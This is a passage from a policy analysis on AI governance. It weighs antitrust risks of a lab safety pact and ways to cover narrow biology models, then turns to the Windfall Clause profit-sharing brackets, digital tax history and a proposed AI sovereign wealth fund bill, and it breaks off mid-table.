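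Adding narrow developers could also turn the pact into a division of the market. If the General lab agreed not to make protein models and, in return, the Drug designer agreed never to train a general model, they would be dividing a market between possible competitors, however they described the deal. A rule that puts the same limit on every general model, whoever trains it, is much easier to defend. Drafters should therefore define which models the pact limits and avoid assigning fields to companies.

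A law authorising the pact would give the laboratories the surest protection from antitrust liability. Attending a White House meeting is not enough, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that approval from officials who lack legal authority to grant immunity does not protect a cartel. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence for actions under certain voluntary agreements if the government formally approves and supervises them. It is uncertain whether a president would use the Act to slow AI down.

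### Do the rules protect the large labs?

Critics have long suspected that big AI companies ask for regulation to burden smaller rivals. OpenAI's leaders anticipated part of this charge in 2023. The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar".

Whether an agreement entrenches its members depends largely on what it requires companies to do. A limit on the most capable models holds back the leaders and lets everyone else catch up, while a fixed cost favors the leaders. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits, the General lab would spend 0.05% of its sales, but the Legal-assistant firm would lose its entire profit.

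A newcomer that reaches the limit is the harder case, because it must then demonstrate safeguards, possibly using methods and tests that existing members wrote. OpenAI's current benchmark is its own private code, which no rival can use to check its score. Altman and Brockman wrote that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power.

Companies have used standards bodies to block competitors before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had filled an association's annual meeting with new members to vote against a standard allowing plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A pact among AI labs would be easier to trust if an outside body chose the test data, judged the safeguards and admitted any developer that met published criteria. The pact should also charge nothing to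 companies well below the limit, so all three narrow developers would pay nothing.

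## Bringing dangerous narrow systems into a safety agreement

A pact among the leading laboratories leaves out nearly every developer of narrow AI. That makes sense if the danger is a race towards superintelligence. But some drafters also want to prevent catastrophes that could happen without superintelligence, such as an attack with a pathogen designed with the help of a biology model.

Governments accepted this wider aim in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed at a summit in England in November 2023. The declaration uses "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models and for "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", provided they match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. How this condition applies to a narrow model is unclear, since a protein model cannot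 match a chat model at conversation. The natural reading is that a narrow model must be at least as good as any other model at the dangerous task. Nobody has had to settle the question, because the declaration imposes no binding duties.

### The American threshold for biology models

US President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had applied the same idea two days earlier, using numerical thresholds. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA, RNA and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much, according to the text in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Developers had to report their plans, how they protected the model's parameters and how they tested for dangerous abilities, but the order did not restrict training.

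President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In August 2026, *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of biological threats by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, found that the United States still had no federal framework for biological AI models.

Several existing models would exceed the old threshold. EvolutionaryScale published its own training compute figure for ESM3, a protein model. The figures for the other models are estimates, calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

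| Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 (DNA) | 1.3×10^22 | One-eighth |
| xTrimoPGLM (proteins) | 6×10^23 | 6 times |
| ESM3, largest version (proteins) | 1.1×10^24 | 11 times |
| Evo 2, largest version (DNA) | 2.2×10^24 | 22 times |
| The Drug designer's model | 2×10^24 | 20 times |

Even Evo 2 would have needed about 45 times as much training compute to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in the state laws. An agreement meant to cover the largest biology models by training compute therefore needs a separate, lower threshold for them, as the 2023 order had.

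### How much danger the biological tools pose

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to laboratory automation. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that 367 of them might have had frontier capabilities and that the team assessed 57 in detail. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the team rated 13 of the 57 red, meaning it recommended action, and 15 amber. The other 29 needed no immediate action. At least eight of the 13 red tools (more than 60%) were open source.

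The team chose the 57 tools from the most advanced ones, so the share of all biology tools that are dangerous is probably lower than a quarter. If no other tool deserved a red rating, it would be about 1%. The team also considered how mature and available each tool was, so an open tool probably scored worse than an equally capable closed one. That may explain some of the 60%.

Assessments from 2026 express little alarm about current capabilities. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, described steady, incremental progress and found that large biology models still struggled with cases unlike their training data. In August, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quoted a RAND study's lead author, who said that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed".

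The case for covering these tools therefore depends mainly on what later ones could do. But waiting for clear proof of danger is risky, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Dangerous skill in general models

General models now have some of the skills that worried the Bletchley signatories. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network with no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

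The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute had already concluded from earlier tests that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, a lab can produce a model capable of hacking without setting out to build one.

Something similar is happening in biology. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that Anthropic judged in June 2026 that two of its general models could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. They also cite a 2026 study in which beginners with chat models were 4.16 times more accurate on biology tasks than beginners with only the internet. Participants did all the tasks on a computer, and a lack of hands-on laboratory skill still stops many people, so the gain in accuracy probably overstates how much closer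 the models brought anyone to a working weapon.

An agreement that covers frontier general models therefore already covers much of the danger. It leaves little need to cover narrow systems for cyberattacks separately. The case for covering narrow systems is stronger in biology. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some specialised tools could make more deadly attacks possible, which is a different problem from helping beginners carry out attacks. Teran also found that purpose-built tools still outperform large biology models at particular tasks.

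*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) warns that general agents may also let people use specialised tools that they could not operate themselves. An agreement could require an agent's developer to monitor how the agent uses hazardous tools. The Forum, whose members build such agents, thinks they can do this, although they cannot monitor every tool in circulation. The General lab would pay for the monitoring, and the academics who wrote the tools would have no new duties. But this method fails when people download a general model and run it on their own computers, and a duty could then apply only to the narrow tool.

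### A list of hazardous domains

The simplest way to include narrow systems is to list subjects, such as pathogens, toxic chemicals and attacks on computer networks, and cover any model built to work on them, whatever its size. Developers usually know which subject their model is for, and inspectors can often find out from a published paper.

A broad entry such as "biology" would cost far too much. If every covered tool needed a full assessment at $100,000, the price assumed earlier for a test of breadth, assessing the 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index would cost $113 million. Universities would have to pay most of that. A large drug company can afford an assessment, but a doctoral student who has built a model to study enzymes can't, and might abandon the project or keep it secret.

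Narrower entries cost less but lead to arguments about what they cover. For example, a list might cover models that design proteins but not models that only predict their shapes, although researchers often use the two together. Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss risks that arise when people combine tools in new ways. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues similarly recommend that rules identify dangerous functions instead of relying on static lists.

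The list also has to keep up with the science, so a technical body could add entries that each last six months while governments decide whether to keep them.

### A lower threshold for certain kinds of data

A drafter could instead revive the 2023 approach and set a compute threshold for models trained on hazardous data. This is the cheapest option for academic laboratories. Performing 10^23 FLOP costs about $170,000, assuming a leading chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4×10^14 operations a second in practice. Most student projects would stay well below that, and a developer who exceeded it could usually afford to write a report.

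A regulator can check the total computing power used in training fairly easily, but it is harder to check what data the developer used and how much computing power went into each part. The word "primarily" also leaves a large gap. If 40% of a 5×10^25 FLOP training run goes to biological sequences and the rest to ordinary text, the developer has used 2×10^25 FLOP on biology, 200 times the special threshold. But the model was not trained primarily on biological data, so only the 10^26 threshold applies, and the training run falls below it. Drafters can fix this by applying the special threshold to the compute used on biological data, whatever else the model was trained on.

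The main weakness of a compute threshold is harder to fix. GovAI points out that training compute may be a poor measure of how dangerous a biology model is, and Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest resources. Evo 1's developers thought it risky enough to leave some virus data out of its training, even though the training took only about an eighth of the compute in the 2023 threshold. A lower threshold would cover models like Evo 1, but it would also cover many models that nobody worries about.

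### A test of dangerous ability

The most direct rule is to cover any model that can do something dangerous. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that an American regulator be able to cover models below the general compute threshold if they exceed a set level of biological capability or were trained on biological data. The regulator would then examine, among other things, whether a model could help non-experts fill gaps in their practical knowledge or help someone get around existing safety controls.

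Some of these questions suit chat models better than narrow tools. A model that only returns the shape of a protein cannot coach a beginner, so it would automatically pass that part of the test. It is harder to tell whether its output would help an expert do harm, and finding out through laboratory experiments might require creating the hazard. GovAI cautions that adversarial testing of biological tools may be too dangerous and costly, and suggests regular assessments based on published research instead.

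Even the large labs' tests are hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Small firms would have fewer specialists and less money for the same work, so an agreement that let each developer design its own test would get poor results from many of them.

If dangerous models are rare, even a decent test will flag more harmless models than dangerous ones. For example, if 10 of 1,000 narrow models are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 9 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones, and miss one dangerous model. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look by experts, not an immediate ban.

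Drafters can limit the burden on developers by deciding in advance which results trigger which duties. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) proposes "if-then" rules that link specific hazardous capabilities to specific policy responses. If most of the dangerous thresholds are still some way off, most developers would have little to do at first beyond answering questions about their models. When a tool crossed a threshold, the corresponding duty would apply without a new round of negotiations.

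The three rules would treat the Drug designer and the Robot maker as follows:

| Rule | Drug designer | Robot maker |
|---|---|---|
| List of domains | Covered if the list includes protein models, even if this one is harmless | Not covered, unless it adapts its robots for biology laboratories and the list includes laboratory automation |
| Threshold of 10^23 for biological data | Covered, if measurements of protein shapes count as well as sequences | Not covered, because it uses no biological data |
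| Test of dangerous ability | Has to take the test, and is covered only if the model shows a listed ability | Not covered, because moving boxes is not a listed ability |

The drug designer could reasonably object to the first two results, which depend on its subject and its computing bill. The third result depends on what the agreement is supposed to prevent, but takes the longest to obtain.

### Using the rules in stages

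A drafter can use a domain list to decide who fills in a short form, have experts review any that look worrying, and keep full testing for the most serious cases. If a form costs $500, an expert review $5,000 and a full test $100,000, then 1,131 forms, 367 reviews and 57 tests, based on the Global Risk Index, would cost about $8.1 million, compared with $113 million for fully testing every tool.

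Any run that uses more than 10^23 FLOP on biological data could go straight to expert review, so that a large developer could not avoid attention by describing its model vaguely on the form. The stages would still miss some dangerous tools, because a reviewer who relies on papers and forms cannot see what a developer leaves out.

Governments should pay for the reviews and tests of academic models, because the research benefits the public and a university team that gives its tool away has no revenue from it to cover a $100,000 bill. RAND is also developing a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools. It would be useful for the first form, although RAND does not intend it as a safety certificate.

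An agreement covering biology tools would need more countries than one covering frontier general models. Teams in 76 countries built the 1,131 tools, and the 57 tools assessed in detail came from 24 countries. The United States and China could probably stop most frontier training between them, but researchers elsewhere could keep publishing biology models. A pact among AI companies would reach even fewer of these developers, because university groups have no reason to join it.

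### Would other laws do this better?

Some biosecurity specialists would put more effort into the point where a digital design becomes a physical substance. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends screening at companies that make DNA to order, laboratories that customers operate remotely and other such points. A DNA company can check both the order and the customer. The check is the same whether the design came from a narrow model, a general model or a person without AI, so drafters don't have to define "narrow".

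In the United States, this screening is still voluntary. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in February 2026 that would make it compulsory. But Teran reports concerns that the bill relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, which may not be enough when AI can design new ones. Better screening tools catch some of the new sequences, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and their makers will have to keep improving them. The commission accepts that no single measure can close all the gaps.

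Laboratory accidents need attention too. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will bring more people and more ambitious experiments into biology, including newcomers who work outside normal safety systems. Licensing a protein model does not fix a badly run laboratory, but money for inspections and training would help, whether or not the scientists used AI. Britain is taking another direct approach with its AI Biosecurity Lab, which has up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

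The argument for using existing law is strongest for the Robot maker. A faulty warehouse robot can kill a worker but not a million people, and investigators can usually establish what happened. Workplace regulators can then stop the machines, courts can award compensation and the maker can repair the fault. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 also requires outside checks on certain machine-learning components that perform safety functions. Adding the company to a safety agreement on catastrophic risk would duplicate this work.

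Product law works less well for the Drug designer because medicines regulators examine its drugs, but an attacker would want its model. If someone used the model to cause $100 billion in damage, the company's yearly profit of $150 million would cover only 0.15% of the loss, so the threat of paying compensation cannot make the company careful enough. As long as the company keeps the model private, the agreement could mainly require good security and a record of who uses the model.

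The agreement should also require a documented assessment of possible misuse before a developer releases the parameters of a powerful biology model. Researchers often press developers to share their work, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind loosened access to AlphaFold 3 within six months after scientists complained. They also report that other researchers undid the precautions in Evo 1 once its parameters were public. Reviewers should have a short deadline so that harmless models are not held up for months.

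## Sharing profits whatever technology earned them

A revenue-sharing scheme can base payments only on how much a company earns, so nobody has to decide whether a system is general or narrow. The Windfall Clause does this with a contract that requires donations only in years when a company's profit is extremely large relative to the world economy. The payment formula doesn't include a FLOP figure, a breadth test or a list of AI products.

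### The payment brackets

The formula that O'Keefe and colleagues offer as an illustration works like income tax. It starts with a company's yearly profit before income tax, including its subsidiaries' profits, and compares it with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Each slice of profit then has its own rate. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which charts October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts GWP for 2026 just above $128 trillion. At exactly $128 trillion, the brackets are:

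| Profit as a share of GWP | The same slice in dollars | Share of the slice to donate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $128 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

If *P* is the company's profit and *G* is GWP, the payment in each bracket is:

- nothing, if *P* is below 0.001*G*
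- 0.01 × (*P* − 0.001*G*), if *P* is between 0.001*G* and 0.01*G*
- 0.00009*G* + 0.2 × (*P* − 0.01*G*), if *P* is between 0.01*G* and 0.1*G*
- 0.01809*G* + 0.5 × (*P* − 0.1*G*), if *P* is higher still

A company with a profit of 2% of GWP, or $2.56 trillion, would pay $11.5 billion on the second slice and $256 billion on the third. The total of $267.5 billion is about 10% of its profit. Each rate applies only to its own slice, so a company that earns more always keeps more.

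O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits above 1% of gross world product as the real windfall, and they found no company in history that had earned so much. The 1% rate on profits below that level has a legal purpose, because a company that has already made small payments will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract.

### What the five developers would pay

The results below assume that the invented profits are before tax and that all five companies have signed.

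| Developer | Yearly profit or loss | Payment | Growth in profit needed to reach the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| General lab | Operating loss of $2 billion | Nothing | Has no profit yet |
| Conglomerate | $130 billion | $20 million | Already above it |
| Robot maker | $300 million | Nothing | 427-fold |
| Drug designer | $150 million | Nothing | 853-fold |
| Legal-assistant firm | $20 million | Nothing | 6,400-fold |

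The flat 20% levy considered earlier took $26 billion from the Conglomerate, 1,300 times as much.

The Conglomerate's payment also depends heavily on which estimate of GWP the contract uses. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected $126.3 trillion, which would raise the payment to $37 million. The IMF's alternative figure of $222.8 trillion, which adjusts for price differences between countries, would cut it to zero. O'Keefe and colleagues expect few costly disputes about GWP, and they are probably right when the rate is 1%. But for a company in the 20% bracket, switching between the April and October forecasts would change the payment by about $3 billion, so the contract should name the estimate and the date on which it becomes final.

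A bigger uncertainty is whether the clause covers profit from advertising. The Conglomerate's AI sales are $60 billion, less than half the trigger, so AI sales alone could not have produced a payment. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the clause as covering a windfall "from the development of advanced AI", but their formula counts all of a company's profit. A signatory's lawyers could use that mismatch to argue that the contract never covered advertising. Drafters should state explicitly that all profit counts. Otherwise someone has to decide how much of the profit from an advertisement is due to the AI system that chose who would see it.

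In 2018, Apple's profit was about 0.06% of GWP, and O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company above 0.1%, the oil producer Saudi Aramco. In its 2025 financial year, Apple made a pre-tax profit of about $133 billion, which exceeded the trigger of $118 billion based on the IMF's GWP figure for 2025. The clause would have cost Apple roughly $145 million, mostly because of its phone sales.

### Choosing whom to ask

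The formula doesn't need a test for general AI, but someone still has to decide which companies to approach. O'Keefe and colleagues define a "firm" as any body that builds or uses, or tries to build or use, AI capable of producing windfall profits. That includes companies that only use AI and, in principle, universities and nations. A drug company with a narrow protein model would qualify if the model could produce windfall profits.

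Covering profits from any technology adds little burden, because a company whose profits stay well below the trigger owes nothing and large companies already publish audited accounts. A drafter could approach every frontier developer, plus any company that uses AI heavily and makes more than about $13 billion a year in profit, a tenth of the trigger. Frontier developers need separate mention because some of them make no profit.

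### Large sales without a profit

Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, so Anthropic would owe nothing under the illustrative brackets even if it had no costs.

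Its accounts also show how much depends on the definition of profit:

| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Operating result | Loss of $567 million |
| Operating result before $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations | Profit of about $1.4 billion |
| Adjusted result, which also leaves out pay in shares | Profit of about $2.6 billion |
| Net result | Loss of $23.3 billion |

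Most of the net loss was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares). If the notes fell in value, the same accounting could produce a large paper profit. O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income tax, which doesn't exclude such changes. A clause should probably exclude them. Otherwise, a company might owe a donation because investors had lost confidence in it and its notes had fallen in value.

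The operating loss came mainly from computing capacity that Anthropic had bought at short notice, and the company had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. A lab's spending on growth can therefore determine whether it has any profit to share. That is reasonable if the clause is meant to share wealth that could otherwise go to shareholders, but less satisfactory if the public wanted some return while the lab was growing.

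### A very high trigger

A company could dominate the world economy's most important industry and still pay only a small share of its profit. On a profit of $1 trillion, more than seven times the Conglomerate's, it would owe $8.7 billion, or 0.87%. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the 1% rate with what a typical large American company already gives to charity.

The amount paid under the clause also depends on how earnings are divided among companies. If a single AI company earns $10 trillion in a year, it pays about $1.76 trillion. If ten unrelated companies earn $1 trillion each, they pay $87 billion in total, about a twentieth as much. The public might need just as much support in the second case, since workers can lose their jobs to AI whether one company sells it or ten do.

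O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause suits only unlikely, extreme outcomes and that other outcomes need other policies. A drafter who wants money sooner can lower the brackets. For example, charging 20% on everything above 0.1% of GWP would raise the Conglomerate's bill from $20 million to $400 million. But the original brackets make the promise easy for a board to approve because their expected cost is low.

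American company law limits how much of shareholders' money directors can give away. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts allow reasonable donations and have used the tax deduction limit of 10% of taxable income as a guide. A payment under the clause could be much larger. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge share options that later made an executive very rich.

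*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in 2010 dollars. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion each year from then on. After discounting at 10% a year, the report puts the expected cost of these payments at $649 million, not far above the $447 million in cash that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. But the report discounts by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion.

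Neither figure would alarm the board of a very large company. But if the same payments had a 10% chance of starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion, which a board could hardly describe as ordinary philanthropy. The legal argument works best for companies whose windfall is unlikely or far off, and some AI developers may no longer be in that position.

### Moving the profit elsewhere

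A signatory might assign its profits to a subsidiary that has not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues sensibly propose binding the parent company and adding up the profits of the whole group. Tax authorities often struggle to tax profits that companies book abroad, but a private contract can count them wherever they arise. Paying the profits out as dividends first should not let a signatory avoid sharing them either, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays shareholders.

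It is harder to prevent a signatory from selling its AI system to a company that the clause doesn't cover. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the signatory would demand the system's full value and that this price would count as profit, so the signatory would still owe a share of it. This works if everyone knows what the system is worth, but if the signatory sells before its value is clear, much of the eventual profit can go unshared.

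Suppose a company's AI system has a 5% chance of earning $2.56 trillion in a single year and otherwise earns nothing. Ignoring risk and delay, a fair price for it is $128 billion. If the company sold it at that price and had no other profits, it would owe nothing, because payments start only when profits exceed $128 billion. If it kept the system, it would have a 5% chance of owing $267.5 billion, an expected payment of $13.4 billion. The company and a buyer not bound by the clause could share that saving. The contract could prevent this by requiring the buyer of any major AI system to accept the clause too.

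Companies could also pay less by shifting profits between years. If GWP stays at $128 trillion, a company that earns $1.2 trillion in each of two years pays about $21 billion in total, while one that earns nothing in the first year and $2.4 trillion in the second pays about $236 billion. Managers would therefore try to spread profits evenly, perhaps by bringing forward spending or delaying sales. Averaging profits over five years would weaken that incentive and treat a lab with long early losses more fairly.

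### Investors who avoid signatories

Investors may prefer companies that have not signed, although these brackets would hardly affect a company whose profits they expect to stay below 1% of gross world product. The brackets would deter them more from a project that could earn much larger profits. A project that returns 20% before tax would leave its owners with 5.8% in the 50% bracket, assuming American corporate tax of 21% and no deduction for the donation.

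O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving new investors preferred shares, with a claim on windfall profits that ranks ahead of the charity's. This would help the company raise money, but it could also leave little profit for the clause to cover. If a start-up has 100 shares when it signs and later issues 300 that the clause cannot touch, only a quarter of its profit remains covered, and a 20% rate yields just 5% of the total. Young AI companies sell new shares so often that this could happen without any attempt to cheat. These companies would do better to accept a slightly higher cost of capital, or to wait for competitors to sign as well.

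### Enforcing the promise

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised a more basic objection. A company with an $11 trillion profit might spend trillions looking for a loophole, but the contract's drafters have to close every loophole years earlier on an ordinary budget. If they spend $10 million protecting $10 trillion, the company has a million times their budget at stake. Leike could find no clear case of a court system coping with such an imbalance.

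Leike's figures overstate how much a company would owe under this version of the clause. A company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion at today's GWP, and a rational company would not spend more than that to avoid the bill. Legal spending also has diminishing returns. But even a modest chance of escaping a $2 trillion bill would justify extraordinary legal spending.

A commenter on Leike's critique pointed out that rich governments might have reason to help the other side. O'Keefe agreed, and suggested naming one or a few recipients with a clear right to sue, and making the company pay the legal costs of anyone enforcing the clause. The contract could also borrow lenders' safeguards, such as rules on accounting and on where the company is based. These ideas would help, especially naming a single recipient, because millions of beneficiaries with tiny claims would struggle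 to organise a lawsuit.

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a legal project that its author shelved in 2023, concluded that the clause could be practically unenforceable under English law because useful remedies are lacking. English courts usually respond to a broken contract by awarding damages. When a loss depends on future events, they estimate the chance that it would have occurred and award nothing if that chance is too speculative. If the General lab sold its best system before earning a windfall, the charity would have to persuade a judge that a loss-making company had a real prospect of earning more than 1% of world output.

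A court can instead order a company to keep its promise, but English courts will not do this if the promise was a pure gift, or if keeping it would make the company break a contract with an innocent buyer. The charity should therefore give something in return for the promise. A day's notice before any transfer of important AI rights would also let the charity ask a court to stop the sale, which is much easier than recovering the money afterwards.

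Even after a windfall, a company might gain from refusing to pay. If it owes $267.5 billion, sees a 60% chance of losing in court and expects $2 billion in legal costs, refusing would cost it $162.5 billion on average. That is $105 billion less than paying, before subtracting the cost of any damage to its reputation. American contract law implies a duty of good faith that might prohibit some of these manoeuvres. English courts are traditionally hostile to such duties, so *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends stating the contract's purpose at the start and listing each forbidden transaction.

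Publicity could also create a risk. If many labs publicly encouraged one another to sign, the British competition authority might treat the campaign as collusion, void the contracts and fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide sales, or up to $4 billion for the General lab. According to the analysis, this is unlikely, but companies should still sign quietly. A company that does so may earn less public goodwill, which O'Keefe and colleagues count among the main reasons to sign at all.

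A company can also get out of a profit-sharing promise without a lawsuit. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with the excess to go to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, and the nonprofit received a stake of about a quarter of the company instead. The new arrangement may or may not prove worse for the public. But whoever holds a claim on distant profits can agree to trade it away, so a Windfall Clause should let the recipient give up its rights only with the approval of a court or another outside body.

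A tax would be more reliable, since governments can compel payment and close loopholes as companies find them. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. They prefer the clause for now because it can send money abroad, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it.

### What happened when governments tried to tax digital business

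Tax officials have already faced a problem like that of separating AI businesses from others. In 2015, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, concluded that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to separate digital business from the rest of the economy for tax purposes, because the digital economy was becoming the economy itself. Banks, shops and carmakers all depended on software and data, and they are now adopting AI in much the same way.

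In 2020, countries negotiating through the OECD drew up a tax plan that covered automated digital services, such as search engines and social media, and businesses that sell to consumers. The plan needed long lists of what belonged in each group. In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to replace those groups with a rule covering companies with worldwide sales above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. A quarter of their profit above that margin would become taxable in the countries where their customers are.

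Of the five developers, only the Conglomerate meets both conditions. A 10% margin on its $400 billion in sales is $40 billion. Its profit exceeds that by $90 billion, of which its customers' countries could tax $22.5 billion. The General lab has large enough sales but no profit. As with the Windfall Clause, profit from advertising counts the same as profit from AI.

The 2021 plan did exclude mining, oil and regulated banking. Each exclusion brings back part of the problem of deciding which profits count. For example, a company that runs both a bank and a payments app has to separate their accounts. Exempting oil from a Windfall Clause would spare Saudi Aramco, but people would then argue over whether the exemption covered profits from any AI system that Aramco used to find oil. It would be simpler not to ask oil companies to sign.

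The OECD plan stalled despite its simple coverage rule. Negotiators published a treaty in October 2023 but missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. The treaty cannot take effect without the United States, where so many of the covered companies are based, and President Trump rejected the wider tax deal in January 2025. The main obstacle was who would gain and lose tax revenue, and no definition of the covered companies could have removed it.

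Some countries have taxed a few digital services on their own. Since 2020, Britain has charged large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces 2% of the revenue they earn from British users, and France charges a similar group 3%. These taxes leave out most of the digital economy, but they collect money. The OECD's 2015 conclusion is therefore a stronger argument against separate rules for everything digital, or everything that uses AI, than against taxing a short list of named products.

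### Should the companies that create the danger pay more?

A profit-based scheme sets payments without regard to who creates the risk. The General lab trains one of the most powerful models in the world and pays nothing, while the Conglomerate pays partly because it sells advertisements. If the General lab caused $100 billion in damage during a year of losses, the clause would provide nothing for the victims. Compensation for accidents has to come from liability law or compulsory insurance.

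The clause might even make the danger worse. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that it would mainly benefit companies' managers and leave power more concentrated than ordinary corporate governance would. That worry is most convincing if managers help choose where the donations go, because they could then direct huge sums that would otherwise belong to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to win their support. An independent recipient would be safer, even if fewer companies signed.

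Whether the source of the profit should matter depends on why the public has a claim to it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that humanity will have borne the risks of developing AI, and they add elsewhere that taxpayers paid for much of the underlying research. These reasons support a claim on AI companies' profits in particular, but offer little support for a claim on an oil producer's. Their other main argument is that extreme inequality is harmful, because it gives a few shareholders too much power and because an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. By that argument, a trillion dollars in profit should be treated the same whether it came from a narrow drug-design model, a chatbot or oil.

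The inequality argument fits this clause better, since a company owes nothing until it is extraordinarily rich. A drafter who accepts that argument should count all profit and leave the control of dangerous training to a safety agreement, which can bind the General lab while it is still losing money. If the main aim is instead to make AI developers pay for the risks they impose, the drafter will need a charge that begins much earlier and applies to AI activity itself, which is hard to define.

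## Sharing revenue or ownership within a defined AI industry

The most detailed attempt to define AI activity for payment purposes is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would take half of each covered company's stock instead of a share of profit, so unlike the Windfall Clause, it could collect from a lab that is still losing money. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to become law.

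### What the bill counts as AI

The bill covers a company if more than $200 million of its yearly gross receipts come from one or more of these businesses:

- AI data centres, meaning sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", or any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for its hardware or at least 20 kilowatts for a single rack of servers
- AI computing infrastructure, meaning chips and products containing chips that buyers will use in such a data centre, or to train or run models at scale
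- AI services, meaning the development, distribution or sale of a model trained with at least 10^25 operations
- advanced robotics, meaning research on, or production of, machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks at least partly without direct human control

The list doesn't distinguish between general and narrow systems, and the bill never defines artificial intelligence. Only the AI services clause has a compute threshold. The second half of the data-centre definition doesn't require any AI, so it would cover a large bitcoin mine that cools its machines in liquid.

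The bill also reaches any business "engaged in activities related to" these four things, which makes the $200 million test hard to apply. Suppose a manufacturer has $1 billion in sales, including $150 million from cooling pumps for AI data centres. If the pumps are a separate business, the company is below the threshold, but if the whole company is one business with related activities, all $1 billion counts. The bill counts only receipts from AI businesses, not money from all sources as Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* claims, but a broad reading of "related to" could lead to much the same result.

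The Sanders bill's threshold of $200 million in AI receipts is low for such a large transfer. California, New York and Illinois don't impose their heavier paperwork on a frontier developer until its corporate group has $500 million in revenue. Under the bill, a company would lose half its stock if its AI receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million. If a company at the threshold were worth $2 billion, one more sale could cost its owners $1 billion. Managers would therefore have a strong incentive to keep receipts below the threshold. A stake that rose gradually with receipts would avoid this problem.

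### The five developers under the bill

| Developer | Relevant clause | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| General lab | AI services, at 50 times the compute threshold | Gives up half its stock |
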